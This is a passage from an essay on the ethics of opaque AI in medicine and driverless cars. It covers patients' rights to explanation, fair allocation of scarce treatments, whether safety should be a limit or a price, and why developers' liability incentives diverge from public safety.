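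He also answers London's comparison with lithium. A doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows why this patient should have it. The patient has unstable moods, and lithium helped people with the same problem in trials. The doctor can look up the trials' success rates and who took part. With a black box, the doctor may see a probability of success without knowing which facts about the patient produced it.

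Chan is right that there is a difference. A lithium trial tests one treatment for one condition, whereas a trial of a black box tests the policy of following its advice, whatever it recommends. A good result gives the doctor a reason to follow the policy but no separate reason for the particular recommendation. That makes the advice harder to explain to a patient, but no less likely to be right.

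The strongest objection to Chan's rule is that software is most useful when it disagrees with the doctor and is right. In Microsoft's study, the system diagnosed very hard cases correctly 47 percentage points more often than physicians did, so on average it found a diagnosis that a physician missed in at least 47 of every 100 such cases. These diagnoses wouldn't all be lost under Chan's rule, because a diagnosis is often easier to check than to think of. For example, if the software suggests a rare infection, a blood test may confirm it or rule it out.

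Forecasts are harder to confirm, because no test can show this afternoon that a patient will develop sepsis tonight or die within a month. The rule would therefore cause the most problems in emergency rooms and intensive care, where doctors have to act on forecasts. The exception for desperate patients doesn't solve this when several of them need the same bed, because none can consent for the others.

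### A procedure that rivals can inspect

*"Just" accuracy?* (Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) accepts that accuracy matters when hospitals share out scarce treatments, since a badly matched organ may fail. But it argues that a fair result also needs a fair procedure, and that patients who may die because someone else got the organ can reasonably ask why. If the system is opaque, there may be nobody who can tell them. Even if a developer leaves occupation and place of residence out of the data, a neural network may still pick them up indirectly from a combination of clinical measurements.

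Rueda and colleagues are less worried about opaque systems when there is enough for everyone. If there are three livers for three patients, the software only has to find the best match for each. Rueda and colleagues would weigh the loss of explanation much more heavily if a fourth patient needed a liver, because the software would then help decide who gets none.

Rueda and colleagues acknowledge the objection that an understandable but less accurate procedure wastes organs, and that the patients who die as a result have a complaint too. *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, because the explanations people want may be impossible to extract.

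Testers can compare outcomes between groups, but they still have to decide which comparison matters. In an invented example, a program estimates each patient's chance of surviving with treatment as either 80% or 20%, and its estimates are accurate for both groups being compared. The higher estimate goes to 50 of 100 patients in the first group and 20 of 100 in the second. A hospital that treated only those patients would miss 10 of the 50 people it could have saved in the first group (20%) and 16 of the 32 in the second (50%).

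The program's predicted chances of survival are equally reliable for both groups, yet the hospital overlooks far more of the second group's potential survivors. It could lower the treatment threshold for the second group, but would then treat some of its members ahead of people with better chances. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that such conflicts are unavoidable when groups differ in their underlying chances and predictions are imperfect. Somebody would have to choose between these kinds of fairness even if they understood how the network worked.

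Patients can therefore demand to see the rule the hospital has chosen, even if nobody can read the network that applies it. Rueda and colleagues similarly want hospitals to explain why they adopted a system, which ethical criteria guide the distribution and what precautions the developer took against bias. This information doesn't explain why the system ranked a particular patient fourth, but it lets her, and people who may need a liver later, argue about the policy.

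### The means to contest a decision

In 2009 Washington, D.C., began rating its schoolteachers with a complex proprietary model, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain the results. In *The Right to Explanation*, Kate Vredenburgh uses the case to argue that people are entitled to explanations from institutions they can't realistically avoid. Without explanations, people can't have an informed say in the rules, plan around them or correct mistakes. She calls these abilities informed self-advocacy.

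Vredenburgh thinks an interest supports a right only if it is important, widespread and under threat. The right must also protect that interest better than the alternatives, without imposing burdens that anyone could reasonably reject. She would therefore require institutions to state the main rules behind a decision and the reasons for those rules, but not to trace every step of a calculation. They would also have to give people free access to experts who can help them use this information.

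*The Right to Explanation* describes an Australian government program that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading people's yearly income evenly across the year. This made seasonal workers appear to have earned money in weeks when they had no work, and the program sent many of them mistaken debt notices. Once campaigners publicised the general method, people could challenge their notices without knowing how the program had handled their own case.

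Experts matter because people often can't recognise an unfair decision. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs and was turned down for all of them. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw that the test might be discriminating against him and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family who could spot the problem.

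Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation, because explanations are superfluous, impossible to obtain or not the best way to protect people. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare to support a right. Vredenburgh's Australian example partly supports their view, since people needed only the general method. But a neural network may have no general method that anyone could state in a paragraph. Vredenburgh accepts that an opaque procedure may then be unacceptable if it distributes serious harms or things people are entitled to.

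Rarity seems a weak objection when lives are at stake. Wrongful convictions may be rare too, but that is no reason to abolish appeals. Karlan and Kugelberg are more convincing when they doubt that people need an explanation to challenge a decision. If a clerk typed a patient's age as 84 instead of 48, her family needs access to the data and someone with the power to correct it and run the program again. If the answer changes, they have shown that the error mattered without learning anything else about the network.

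An appeal also takes time. A patient in a nursing home whose insurer stops paying may have days or weeks to object, but a patient who needs a ventilator may have an hour. The ventilator patient also can't do much to fit the rules better, since he can't become younger or get healthier lungs. Vredenburgh's right can therefore help him mostly at an earlier stage, while the public is still debating the rules. Gillis and Simons argue in *Explanation < Justification* that the appropriate form of explanation depends on who is justifying what to whom. That seems true here, because citizens choosing a policy need different information from a family checking whether the hospital followed it.

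### Candour about the software

*Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (Ibrahim and Hudson, 2026) considers what British hospitals owe patients after something goes wrong. A legal duty of candour there requires healthcare providers to tell patients about serious safety incidents, apologise and give an account of the known facts.

In an invented but realistic case, a 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department feeling weak and slightly confused. Software rates her risk of sepsis as low, so staff see other patients first, and a few hours later she goes into septic shock. Investigators discover that her beta blockers had kept her heart from racing, and a racing heart was one of the signs the software relied on. They can't find out why the software gave so little weight to her confusion, and the company that sells it refuses to disclose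 how the model works.

The hospital could candidly say just that. Ibrahim and Hudson accept that candour doesn't require certainty, and doctors often have to admit that they don't know why a patient got worse. But they distinguish ordinary medical uncertainty from opacity that someone designed into a product. They argue that staff can question a doctor about a bad decision afterwards but may have no way to question the software. They would therefore demand far better explanations from emergency triage software than from a program that predicts missed appointments.

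The software in their example is both complex and secret, and the secrecy is easier to fix. If the company allowed it, investigators could rerun the woman's record with a faster heart rate and see whether the rating changed. Before buying the software, the hospital could also have asked how often it missed sepsis in people on beta blockers. Ibrahim and Hudson count such error rates as part of a meaningful explanation, along with the main factors behind an output and the reasoning in medical terms. Testers can measure the error rates even if nobody understands how the network works.

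Patients are also owed candour before anything goes wrong. Fenech and Buston (2020), in *AI in Cardiac Imaging*, insist that patients should always know when an algorithm is making or helping with a decision, though they don't want full explanations for every system. In a British survey they commissioned, 45% of respondents said AI should help diagnose disease, while 63% said it should not take on other tasks of doctors and nurses, such as breaking bad news. Patients with these views can't know whether to object unless the hospital tells them an algorithm is involved.

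### The last ventilator

Suppose two patients need a hospital's last ventilator. The hospital can hold a lottery, let a doctor decide and give reasons, or consult an oracle that never gives reasons. Assume for now that one patient would survive with the ventilator and the other would die even with it. The lottery picks the right patient 50% of the time, the doctor 70% and the oracle 90%.

| Method | Survivors in 1,000 such cases | Chance of survival for someone equally likely to be either patient |
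|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 500 | 25% |
| Doctor | 700 | 35% |
| Oracle | 900 | 45% |

If people didn't know which patient they would be, they would have a strong reason to agree to the oracle in advance. Few would accept a chance of survival ten percentage points lower so that someone could explain the decision to them if they lost. Some evidence suggests that real people think this way. Rueda and colleagues cite research in which people valued both accuracy and interpretability, but tended to choose accuracy when the two conflicted in allocating scarce medical treatments. Most members of citizens' juries likewise chose accuracy for kidney transplants.

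The choice is harder if both patients could benefit. Say the first has an 80% chance of surviving with the ventilator, the second has a 60% chance, and both will die without it. An oracle that always picks the patient with the better chance gives someone equally likely to be either patient a 40% chance of survival, compared with 35% under a lottery. But it lowers the second patient's chance from 30% to zero. People with chronic lung disease may already know that they would usually be the second patient, and they could reasonably refuse to consent.

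Their complaint has little to do with opacity. A doctor who aimed to save the most lives would also choose the first patient, and could explain why. The lottery involves no reason for preferring either patient, but many people would still consider it fair because everyone can see that both have an equal chance. People should worry about the oracle because its choice may rest on a bad reason that nobody can see. For example, it might favour patients from richer neighbourhoods because they have tended to recover better.

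The hospital can do a good deal about this even if the oracle never explains its choices. It can ask both patients whether they want a ventilator at all, since some people would refuse one. It can publish what the oracle is designed to achieve and its results for different groups, let relatives correct the data, and tell them that an oracle made the choice. The losing patient's family would still not know why the oracle chose the other person. That is a real loss, but avoiding it probably doesn't justify 200 more deaths in every 1,000 cases.

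Now suppose the oracle's owner earns a fee for each assignment. The fee is the same whichever patient gets the ventilator, so it gives the owner no reason to favour either. But the owner earns nothing when the hospital uses a lottery or a doctor instead, so it gains if the hospital overestimates the oracle. It would also earn more if the hospital took ventilators away sooner from patients who were recovering slowly, because each reassignment brings another fee.

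People who consented in advance did so because they believed the oracle was right 90% of the time. If the true figure is 60%, they would have been better off with the doctor. On a real ward, the error in the figure could be hard to detect. Sometimes both patients would have survived with the ventilator and sometimes neither, so a high survival rate may only mean that the patients were healthier. The hospital could check by assigning some ventilators by lottery and comparing the results, but an owner whose income comes from fees has little reason to suggest it. Advance consent is therefore worth much less when the owner supplies the figures.

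### When treatment stops

Intensive care doctors face a related problem when they consider withdrawing life support. Prince and colleagues distinguish treatment that is futile, because it can't realistically achieve its aim, from treatment that might help but uses resources that could do more good for others. Doctors sometimes tell families that nothing more can help even when the main reason for stopping is cost.

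When a hospital withholds treatment, families need to know why. If treatment can't work, they may want to spend the remaining time saying goodbye. If it might work but costs too much, they could look for another hospital or challenge the spending limit. Prince and colleagues consider software that would combine cost and likely benefit in a single measure. If that software were opaque, families might not be able to tell whether treatment was withheld because of its cost or because it was unlikely to help.

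Suppose a hospital pays up to $50,000 per QALY. One patient's treatment would cost $10,000 and bring a tenth of a QALY, or about five weeks in good health. Another's would cost $200,000 and bring two QALYs. Both treatments cost $100,000 per QALY, so the software advises against both. The first patient's family might agree that treatment would bring little benefit, but the second patient would lose years because of a budget. Neither family could tell from the recommendation alone which situation they were in.

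Prince and colleagues argue that greater accuracy may sometimes outweigh a lack of transparency. Better forecasts can help patients make choices that fit their values, and doctors can't always explain their own forecasts either. Relatives who speak for unconscious patients misjudge what the patient would want in a third to a half of cases. This is a good defence of using an opaque forecast as one piece of evidence, and Prince and colleagues want doctors or courts to keep the final responsibility. But the argument doesn't excuse a hospital that conceals its spending limit, because people set that limit and can explain it, however complicated the forecasting software is.

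The forecasts can also appear more accurate than they are. Suppose software predicts that 100 patients will die whatever doctors do. Doctors withdraw treatment from 90 of them, who all die, and continue treating ten, of whom two survive. The software seems right about 98 of the 100, but only the ten who stayed on treatment tested its prediction, and it was wrong about two of them. If developers train the next version on all 100 records, it will learn that such patients almost never survive. Prince and colleagues suggest giving less weight to deaths that earlier predictions may have influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast.

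### The passenger and the pedestrian

Someone who orders a driverless taxi accepts a risk in return for a ride, but a pedestrian crossing the same road hasn't agreed to that risk and gets no ride. Elaine Herzberg was in the pedestrian's position when Uber's test car hit her. Chan's desperate patients are more like the passenger, provided they understand what they are agreeing to.

Not everyone who signs a contract has accepted the risk in this sense. A passenger who relied on misleading safety figures agreed to a different risk from the one he faced. An employee whose company offers only one health plan has little choice about the software her insurer uses. Vredenburgh treats an institution as non-voluntary if people can't avoid its power, or if it distributes something so important that they can't reasonably do without it. Health insurance often meets that description.

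Consent can't be required for every risk, because human drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, and requiring everyone's agreement would ban driving. Driverless cars might make pedestrians safer, in which case most pedestrians would have good reason to welcome them. But a system that is safer overall may not be safer for the people who never chose it.

Suppose human drivers in a region kill 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians a year, and the driverless cars that replace them kill 30 occupants and 50 pedestrians. Total deaths fall from 100 to 80, so someone equally likely to be any of the victims would welcome the change. But people who can't afford a car and walk everywhere would face a higher risk than before so that others could travel more safely. They can fairly ask for separate figures on pedestrian deaths and a say in whether the cars may use their streets.

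## Safety as a constraint and safety as a goal

People who walk everywhere could also ask for a limit on how many pedestrians driverless cars may kill, which a company would have to meet however much it could earn by exceeding it. A supporter of such a limit might say that safety is a constraint on business and not a commercial goal. A cynic might say the same thing to describe how companies already behave, pursuing revenue and doing no more for safety than law and reputation require. The supporter's claim is about how companies ought to behave, so either could be right without the other.

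### What companies do and what they ought to do

The engineer Koopman, who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, supports the cynic's view in *Safety Is Not Their First Priority*. He doesn't believe investors would spend upwards of $100 billion on these vehicles to save lives at a loss. He argues that no chief executive will deliberately bankrupt a company by overspending on safety, and that few customers would pay $1,000 for a robotaxi ride slightly safer than a $20 ride with a human driver. Koopman thinks a company's survival inevitably comes before its own safety goals. Companies may even neglect legal requirements, because the penalty, such as a recall, might not come until after the next round of funding.

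Companies rarely describe themselves this way. In June 2023 the website of Cruise, a robotaxi company, promised that "safety never takes a backseat". Cruise toned down this language after serious crashes that autumn. In *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), a published discussion, the law professor William Widen notes that another developer, Aurora, told American financial regulators that it would do the right thing, but also that it would always have "the best interest of the company and our partners in mind". He says this is simply the traditional duty of a corporation.

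The cynic's claim is about motives, and it may not be true of everyone. Koopman says many people in the industry genuinely believe in safety and do their best to achieve it. But even if the claim were true of every company, it wouldn't show that the law demands the right amount of safety, or that companies may do no more than the law requires. If anything, it would make the supporter's claim more urgent, because companies that do only what others require won't adopt a strict limit on their own.

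### A limit and a price

The supporter wants companies to follow a rule of the form

maximise profit subject to risk ≤ *r*

where *r* is the highest risk allowed. A company could instead weigh deaths against money:

maximise profit − λ × expected deaths

Expected deaths are the average number of deaths if the same decision were repeated many times, and λ is the amount the company deducts for each expected death. Engineers face a similar choice when they design the software. Roff (2018) points out in *The folly of trolleys* that they have to decide whether a system ranks its objectives or trades them off.

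The cynic's company may follow either rule. A law against selling products above a certain risk sets its *r*. Lawsuits and lost customers set its λ, but this λ measures what a death costs the company, not how much the life matters. Koopman's best-known example of the danger is the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a crash. He says companies tend to accept too much risk when changing a design would cost more than settling the expected lawsuits.

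Suppose a company can release an opaque system now, in six months or in twelve months. Waiting gives it time to find and correct errors, but reduces its earnings.

| Release | Earnings (millions of dollars) | Expected deaths | Earnings minus 4 × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 12 | 52 |
| In six months | 80 | 5 | 60 |
| In twelve months | 60 | 2 | 52 |

If λ is $4 million per death, the company waits six months. A company limited to five deaths would also wait six months, because that is the more profitable of the two dates the limit allows. Nobody could tell from this decision alone which rule a company was following.

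Now suppose a competitor fails and releasing immediately would earn 150 million. The company that weighs deaths would get 150 − 48 = 102 million by releasing now, far more than the 60 million from waiting. It values lives as much as before, but the money now outweighs them. It releases, and 12 people can be expected to die, while the company with the limit still waits.

The limit does worse if releasing now still earns $100 million but waiting twelve months earns $79 million instead of $60 million. The company with the limit releases after six months because that earns $80 million, accepting three more expected deaths to gain $1 million. The company that weighs deaths values waiting the full year at 79 − 8 = 71 million, so it waits and reduces expected deaths to two.

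Treating safety as a constraint guards against the temptation to trade it for profit, but gives a company no reason to do better than the constraint requires. A company can avoid both problems by first ruling out the options that don't meet the safety limit, then weighing deaths when it chooses among the rest.

| Situation | Expected deaths with a limit of 5 | Expected deaths with λ = 4 | Expected deaths with both |
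|---|---|---|---|
| Original earnings | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Releasing now earns 150 | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| Waiting twelve months earns 79 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

A higher price on deaths could also stop the company from releasing now for 150 million. If λ were above 9, the company would wait twelve months and expect only two deaths, fewer than under the limit. But if releasing now earned 300 million, λ would have to be above 24. Whoever sets the price has to guess how much the company could earn by releasing early, whereas a limit works without that guess as long as someone enforces it.

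### Nozick, Leveson and Koopman on constraints

The philosopher Robert Nozick used the term "side constraints" for moral limits on how people may treat one another that hold even when breaking them would do more good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates the idea with a bystander who can stop a murderer from killing three people only by killing a fourth, innocent person. If her goal were to minimise murders, she should do it. Nozick thought she must not, because each person's right not to be killed is a limit on what she may do rather than a quantity to maximise.

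Nozick starts from choices within a single life. A patient may sensibly accept a painful operation now for better health later, because the same person suffers and benefits. When one person dies for the sake of others, no one both suffers the harm and gets the benefit. Nozick wrote that there are "only individual people, different individual people, with their own individual lives". A company that subtracts deaths from earnings is open to the same criticism, because it treats them as one person's losses and gains when the owners get the earnings and other people die.

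A limit of five deaths isn't a side constraint in Nozick's sense, though, because a side constraint protects each person. A company within the limit may still earn money in a way that kills five. Nozick considered letting people cross some of each other's boundaries without permission if they paid full compensation. But nobody can compensate the dead, so on his view killing someone would still require that person's consent. He left open whether rights must give way when respecting them would lead to catastrophe.

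Engineers use the word "constraint" more practically. Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at MIT, uses it for a condition that a system must maintain to prevent a serious loss. For example, a train's doors must stay closed while it is moving. In her view, accidents happen because designers or operators fail to enforce such constraints, which can occur even when every part works as intended. After the Lion Air crash, an engineer who followed Leveson would ask why the sensor failed and why nothing stopped the software from relying on that sensor alone. The engineer would also look at the managers who approved the design and the officials who certified it, because Leveson thinks constraints need enforcement at every level, by people who can find out whether the constraints are being met.

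In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman uses the economist Herbert Simon's idea of "satisficing", which means setting a threshold for each requirement and accepting a design that meets them all. He argues that a car that fails one safety requirement is unacceptable even if it greatly exceeds the others, just as extra air won't help someone in a sealed room who has no water. In *Safety Is Not Their First Priority*, he adds that companies should meet a baseline of such requirements "no matter what", but may reasonably trade safety beyond the baseline against other goals, including profit.

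If five deaths is the right baseline, the company that chose $80 million over $79 million acted acceptably by Koopman's standard. That is hard to believe, since the company could have prevented three deaths for about $330,000 each. Koopman expects the industry to keep reducing deaths, and he wants companies to deal with new dangers as they appear, but a company could do both and still refuse a cheap precaution today. Combining a limit with a price seems better here than his view, because the company would then have to take precautions that cost little for the lives they save.

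### Why the limit can't be zero

Some moral theories forbid killing an innocent person whatever the benefits, but it isn't obvious what they imply about actions that only might kill someone. If they forbade every such risk, hardly anyone could do anything. *Duty and Doubt* gives the example of driving to the shops for chocolate, which slightly endangers everyone along the way. Surgeons would have to stop operating on unconscious patients, who can't agree to the risk. Lee-Stronach calls this the paralysis problem in *Morality, Uncertainty*. If the theories forbade only actions that were certain to kill, they would forbid almost nothing, since people are rarely certain of what will happen.

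The natural compromise is a threshold, such as permitting an action only if its chance of killing an innocent person is below 10%. Smith and Jackson (2006) raised a well-known problem for such thresholds in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains. Two skiers are each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. He may shoot a skier who intends to kill, but not an innocent one who doesn't know about the danger. Suppose each skier has a 6% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. Under the 10% threshold, the marksman may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.94², or about 11.6%, so he may not shoot both.

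If he judged each shot separately to avoid the contradiction, the verdict would depend on the number of bullets, and it's hard to see why that number should matter. A single bullet that could hit both skiers would carry a risk of 11.6% and break the rule.

Regulators face the same problem when they decide what a limit applies to. Suppose a law permits any robotaxi ride with less than a one in ten million chance of killing someone. A company whose rides are twice as safe would obey the law on every ride, but if it provided 100 million rides a year, it would kill about five people a year. A limit on each company's total deaths would address this, but ten companies limited to five deaths each could still kill 50 people between them, and a large company might split into smaller ones to evade the limit.

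The philosophers Aboodi, Borer and Enoch suggest limiting the risk to each person instead. The marksman could then shoot both skiers, since neither has more than a 6% chance of being an innocent victim. But Michael Huemer objects that such a rule would allow exposing many people to slightly less than the maximum risk while forbidding exposing one person to slightly more. Suppose nobody may face more than a one in 10,000 chance of death. A company could expose each of a million residents to nine-tenths of that risk and expect 90 deaths, but it couldn't expose a single bystander to twice the permitted risk. These objections are serious for anyone looking for a single rule, but a regulator could limit both the risk to each person and the total number of deaths.

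Thresholds also seem arbitrary, because there is no obvious reason to choose 0.1% rather than 0.2%. Some philosophers avoid them by capping how much benefits can count. In the encyclopedia's example, saving any number of lives counts for at most 100 points, while killing an innocent person counts for minus 1,000. Benefits can then never justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but a large enough benefit can justify up to a 10% risk of killing one.

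The company with the release dates could similarly cap the earnings it counts. With a cap of 100 million, the offer of 150 million would count as only 100 million, and releasing now would score 52 as before. The company would wait six months even though it has no limit on deaths. So weighing lives against money doesn't mean that a high enough offer will always change a company's decision. But the company has to choose the cap, and 100 million is no less arbitrary than a limit of five deaths.

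A company could also take the slogan "safety first" literally and consider profit only when two options are equally safe. The encyclopedia describes a moral theory with this structure as implausibly fanatical, because people would have to reduce the risk of wrongdoing no matter what they had to give up. If each extra month of testing prevented even a tiny fraction of a death on average, the company would never release anything. That would be a mistake if the system could save more people than it killed.

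So some risk has to be acceptable, and we can't derive the exact level from philosophy. A limit can still be binding without that precision. Drivers have to obey a town's speed limit of 30 miles an hour, even though no principle makes 30 the correct number. But they obey it partly because the town chose the number rather than leaving it to the fastest driver.

### Who may set the limit

A developer that sets its own limit on deaths can raise it from five to 12 when someone offers $150 million, and it would then behave just like the company with no limit. Widen thinks financial pressure may cloud developers' decisions about when to deploy. He complains that Aurora's filing didn't make clear whether it would deploy only once it was confident that its software drove more safely than people, or earlier, in the hope that the software would improve. He compares deploying earlier to using people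 on the highways as guinea pigs.

van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, lists rival principles that philosophers have proposed for when one person may expose another to danger. Under the traditional principle in risk analysis, the total benefits must outweigh the total risks. A company could claim to meet it without consulting anyone. Another principle requires the informed consent of each person at risk, which would give every pedestrian a veto.

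Sven Ove Hansson's principle falls between these. He thinks a risk to a person is acceptable if it belongs to "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". A pedestrian might accept some danger from robotaxis because she gains from safer streets overall, or because she endangers others when she drives. But she would have grounds to object if she bore much of the danger and got little in return.

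Maheshwari and Nyholm propose that nobody should have arbitrary power over which safe options are open to other people. This applies most directly to who sets the limit. If a company can decide alone how dangerous a street will be, the people who live there depend on its goodwill, even if it chooses a very low risk. On this view, a strict limit isn't good enough if the company can change it whenever it likes.

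van de Poel doesn't choose a winner. He considers a method in which decision-makers score each option under every moral theory, weight the scores by how likely they think each theory is to be right, and choose the option with the highest average. He rejects it partly because an average doesn't provide reasons that officials could give the public. He would rather have them deliberate until their principles and their judgements about particular cases fit together.

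In practice, this favours a public body that the people at risk can hold to account. Koopman similarly wants cities, passengers and other road users to have a say in the thresholds and in how companies measure whether they meet them. The company should have a say too, since it knows what each precaution would cost. A simple majority vote could be unfair, because people who ride in robotaxis might outnumber the wheelchair users who have to cross in front of the cars.

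### Is "safer than a human driver" enough?

Engineers call the most common threshold for driverless cars "positive risk balance". It means the cars cause no more harm than human drivers would, usually measured per mile. Koopman accepts this as one requirement but thinks it can't be the only one.

It is hard to tell whether a company has met this standard. A new robotaxi has airbags and automatic braking, and it may drive only at low speeds on good roads in fine weather. Averages for human drivers include crashes involving drunk drivers, icy roads and cars more than 20 years old. A robotaxi could therefore beat the average and still be more dangerous than a sober person driving a new car on the same streets. Koopman also writes that no company yet has enough data to draw a statistically credible conclusion about deaths.

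It also matters which human driver the cars are compared with. Koopman imagines a city where every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old with a licence. The law lets 18-year-olds drive, but they are a small share of drivers and most improve within a few years. Streets full of such cars could be more dangerous than today's, although regulators might find no particular defect that would justify a recall.

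Even cars that are safer per mile could lead to more deaths. Suppose driverless cars cause 20% fewer deaths per mile, but rides become so cheap that people travel 50% more miles by car. Total deaths would rise by 20%, because 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. Koopman would therefore prefer to count deaths per person in the population. That measure seems right if the extra miles come from people who switch from trains, which are safer. But if they come from elderly people who couldn't visit their friends before, the trips might be worth some added risk.

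The average also leaves out who dies, so total deaths can fall while pedestrian deaths rise. Koopman imagines an extreme case in which robotaxis reduce American road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but all of the victims are children on crossings near schools, killed by speeding cars that ran a red light. He predicts that the public would not accept this. Public opposition alone doesn't show that the outcome would be wrong, because the public can misjudge risks, but there are also moral reasons to object. The children get no benefit from the ride that kills them, and the deaths follow a pattern that the company could probably do something about.

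Koopman's rule that a car must meet every requirement would take these robotaxis off the road. If human drivers then replaced them, 30,000 more people would die each year, and those people would have a complaint at least as serious as the children's. The company should keep the cars away from schools, which would preserve most of the benefit. If that were impossible, a limit with no exceptions would be hard to defend. Nozick similarly hesitated to say that rights hold even in a catastrophe. Koopman doesn't expect real cases to be so stark. In ordinary cases, where companies can make the cars safer for the people most at risk, a firm limit for each group is a good way to ensure that they do.

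Such limits protect only the groups that someone thinks to test. Koopman's team found that a widely used computer vision system failed to detect people in yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests in long stretches of slightly grainy video. Road workers wear these vests so that drivers will see them, but they make up such a small share of the people on a street that the fault might barely affect the average. Nobody could have found it by reading the network's parameters. Koopman also worries about wheelchair users, who seldom appear in randomly collected data. Testers of an opaque system have to look for such groups deliberately, and they may not anticipate which groups are at risk.

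### The objection that safety sells

A company might reply that it needs no outside limit because customers avoid dangerous products. This is partly true. Koopman notes that some car brands advertise their safety records, and a robotaxi company people consider dangerous is in serious trouble.

If each death cost the company in the original example 3 million dollars in lost sales, it would be left with 64 million if it released now, 65 million if it waited six months and 54 million if it waited twelve. It would therefore wait six months even if it cared only about money. But if customers heard about only half of the deaths, those figures would be 82, 72.5 and 57 million, and the company would release immediately. Customers are especially unlikely to hear about missed diagnoses. They also tend to judge by their own experience, and Koopman says an hour in a seemingly safe car can make people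 complacent. When a car hits a pedestrian, the company loses that person's business only if they also bought rides.

Koopman describes safety in aviation as a given that is the same for every manufacturer, so companies compete on other things, even though few people would knowingly board a dangerous plane. Aviation regulators have also taken part in safety decisions during aircraft design, whereas American car regulators have relied mainly on recalls after the cars were on the road.

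The safety of flying may show that customers and regulators work well together, because a manufacturer can more easily afford an expensive precaution if its competitors have to take it too. It doesn't show what customers could achieve without regulators. Even together they sometimes fail, as they did before the Lion Air crash.

### The objection that every limit puts a price on life

Economists can object that a limit on deaths still puts a price on life. When releasing now would earn 150 million, a limit of five deaths costs the company 70 million and prevents seven deaths, which is 10 million per life. A limit of two deaths would cost another 20 million and prevent three more, or about 6.7 million per life. A regulator who insists on the limit of five but not the limit of two would therefore make the company pay 10 million per life to save the first seven lives, but not 6.7 million per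 life to save three more. An economist would say it is better to choose a price openly and apply it consistently.

This is a good reason to consider costs when choosing the limit. Koopman agrees that costs matter, since at some point further improvements would make cars too expensive for anyone to own. But van de Poel notes that people also care whether a risk is voluntary and who bears it. An analysis that only adds up money and deaths omits both, so a regulator relying on it could put the same price on every life and still treat pedestrians unfairly.

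Officials may use a price to help choose a rule, but that doesn't entitle anyone to buy an exemption from it. A town may consider the cost of delays when it decides where to put traffic lights, but drivers may not run a red light whenever the trip is worth more to them than the fine. Koopman asks how many fire trucks a robotaxi may block if a rich passenger in a hurry is willing to pay the tickets. The town at least has to consider everyone who uses the road, whereas a robotaxi company keeps the earnings from an early release while strangers bear most of the risk.

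The company's estimate of that risk may also be wrong. In the original example, suppose the company that weighs deaths expects releasing now to kill nine people, when the true figure is 12. It calculates 100 − 36 = 64, which is more than the 60 it would get by waiting, so it releases the system. A company with a limit of five that makes the same mistake still waits, because nine is also over the limit. It would release the system only if its estimate fell to five. But when releasing now earns 150 million, the company stands to gain 70 million from an estimate that low, and outsiders who can't follow how the system works would find it hard to prove the estimate wrong.

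## Why developers' incentives diverge from the public's safety

A company can gain from underestimating a risk even if none of its employees wants anyone to die. Economists and safety researchers have explained how honest people who do their jobs reasonably well can run a company that takes less care than the public would want. Some of their explanations apply more to start-ups than to large companies, and others apply to almost any organisation.

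### Deaths the developer doesn't pay for

Suppose a developer could spend $50 million on further tests of a diagnostic system, and the tests would prevent six deaths. Regulators often put a money value on preventing a death by asking what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of a million people would pay $12 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of dying, together they would pay $12 million to prevent one death on average. At that value, preventing six deaths is worth $72 million, which is more than the tests cost.

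The developer, however, compares the $50 million cost of the tests with what the deaths would cost the company. If it considers only money, it will run the tests only if it expects to bear more than $50 million of the $72 million loss, or about 69%.

To make the company pay, a family has to learn that software played a part in the death, decide to sue, and prove that a fault in the software caused it. If each step has a 90% chance of success and courts award the full $12 million, the company expects to bear 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 of the loss, or about 73%, so it runs the tests. Now suppose the system is opaque, and the chance of proving a fault falls to 50% because nobody can trace how it reached its output. The company's share drops to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 40.5%. It now expects to pay about $29 million for the six deaths, so skipping the tests saves it money, even though its managers are as scrupulous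 as before.

Kolt (2023), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, writes that organisations building AI "do not bear the costs of diffuse societal harms". Kolt means damage to whole societies, such as the manipulation of political opinion, where hardly anyone can show a personal loss. A death, by contrast, has a victim whose relatives may sue. But if an opaque system misses a few extra cancers in each of a hundred hospitals, the resulting deaths may be almost as hard to attribute as diffuse harms, since any one of the patients might have died anyway.

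### Catastrophes that a company can't afford

A company can't lose more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this affects people and firms that may be unable to pay court-ordered damages. Say a faulty update could cause $10 billion of harm, and a safeguard costing $20 million would cut the chance of this from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard prevents $50 million of harm on average, so it is worth buying. But a company that owns $1 billion would lose at most that much, so the safeguard reduces its expected loss by only $5 million.

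The problem is usually smaller under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it was careless, than under strict liability, which makes it pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, a company that buys the safeguard escapes liability, so buying it removes the full 1% chance of ruin instead of half of it. In the example, under negligence a company would buy the safeguard if it owned more than $2 billion, while under strict liability it would have to own more than $4 billion. This advantage depends on courts being able to tell whether the company was careful, which is hard if its test records are secret.

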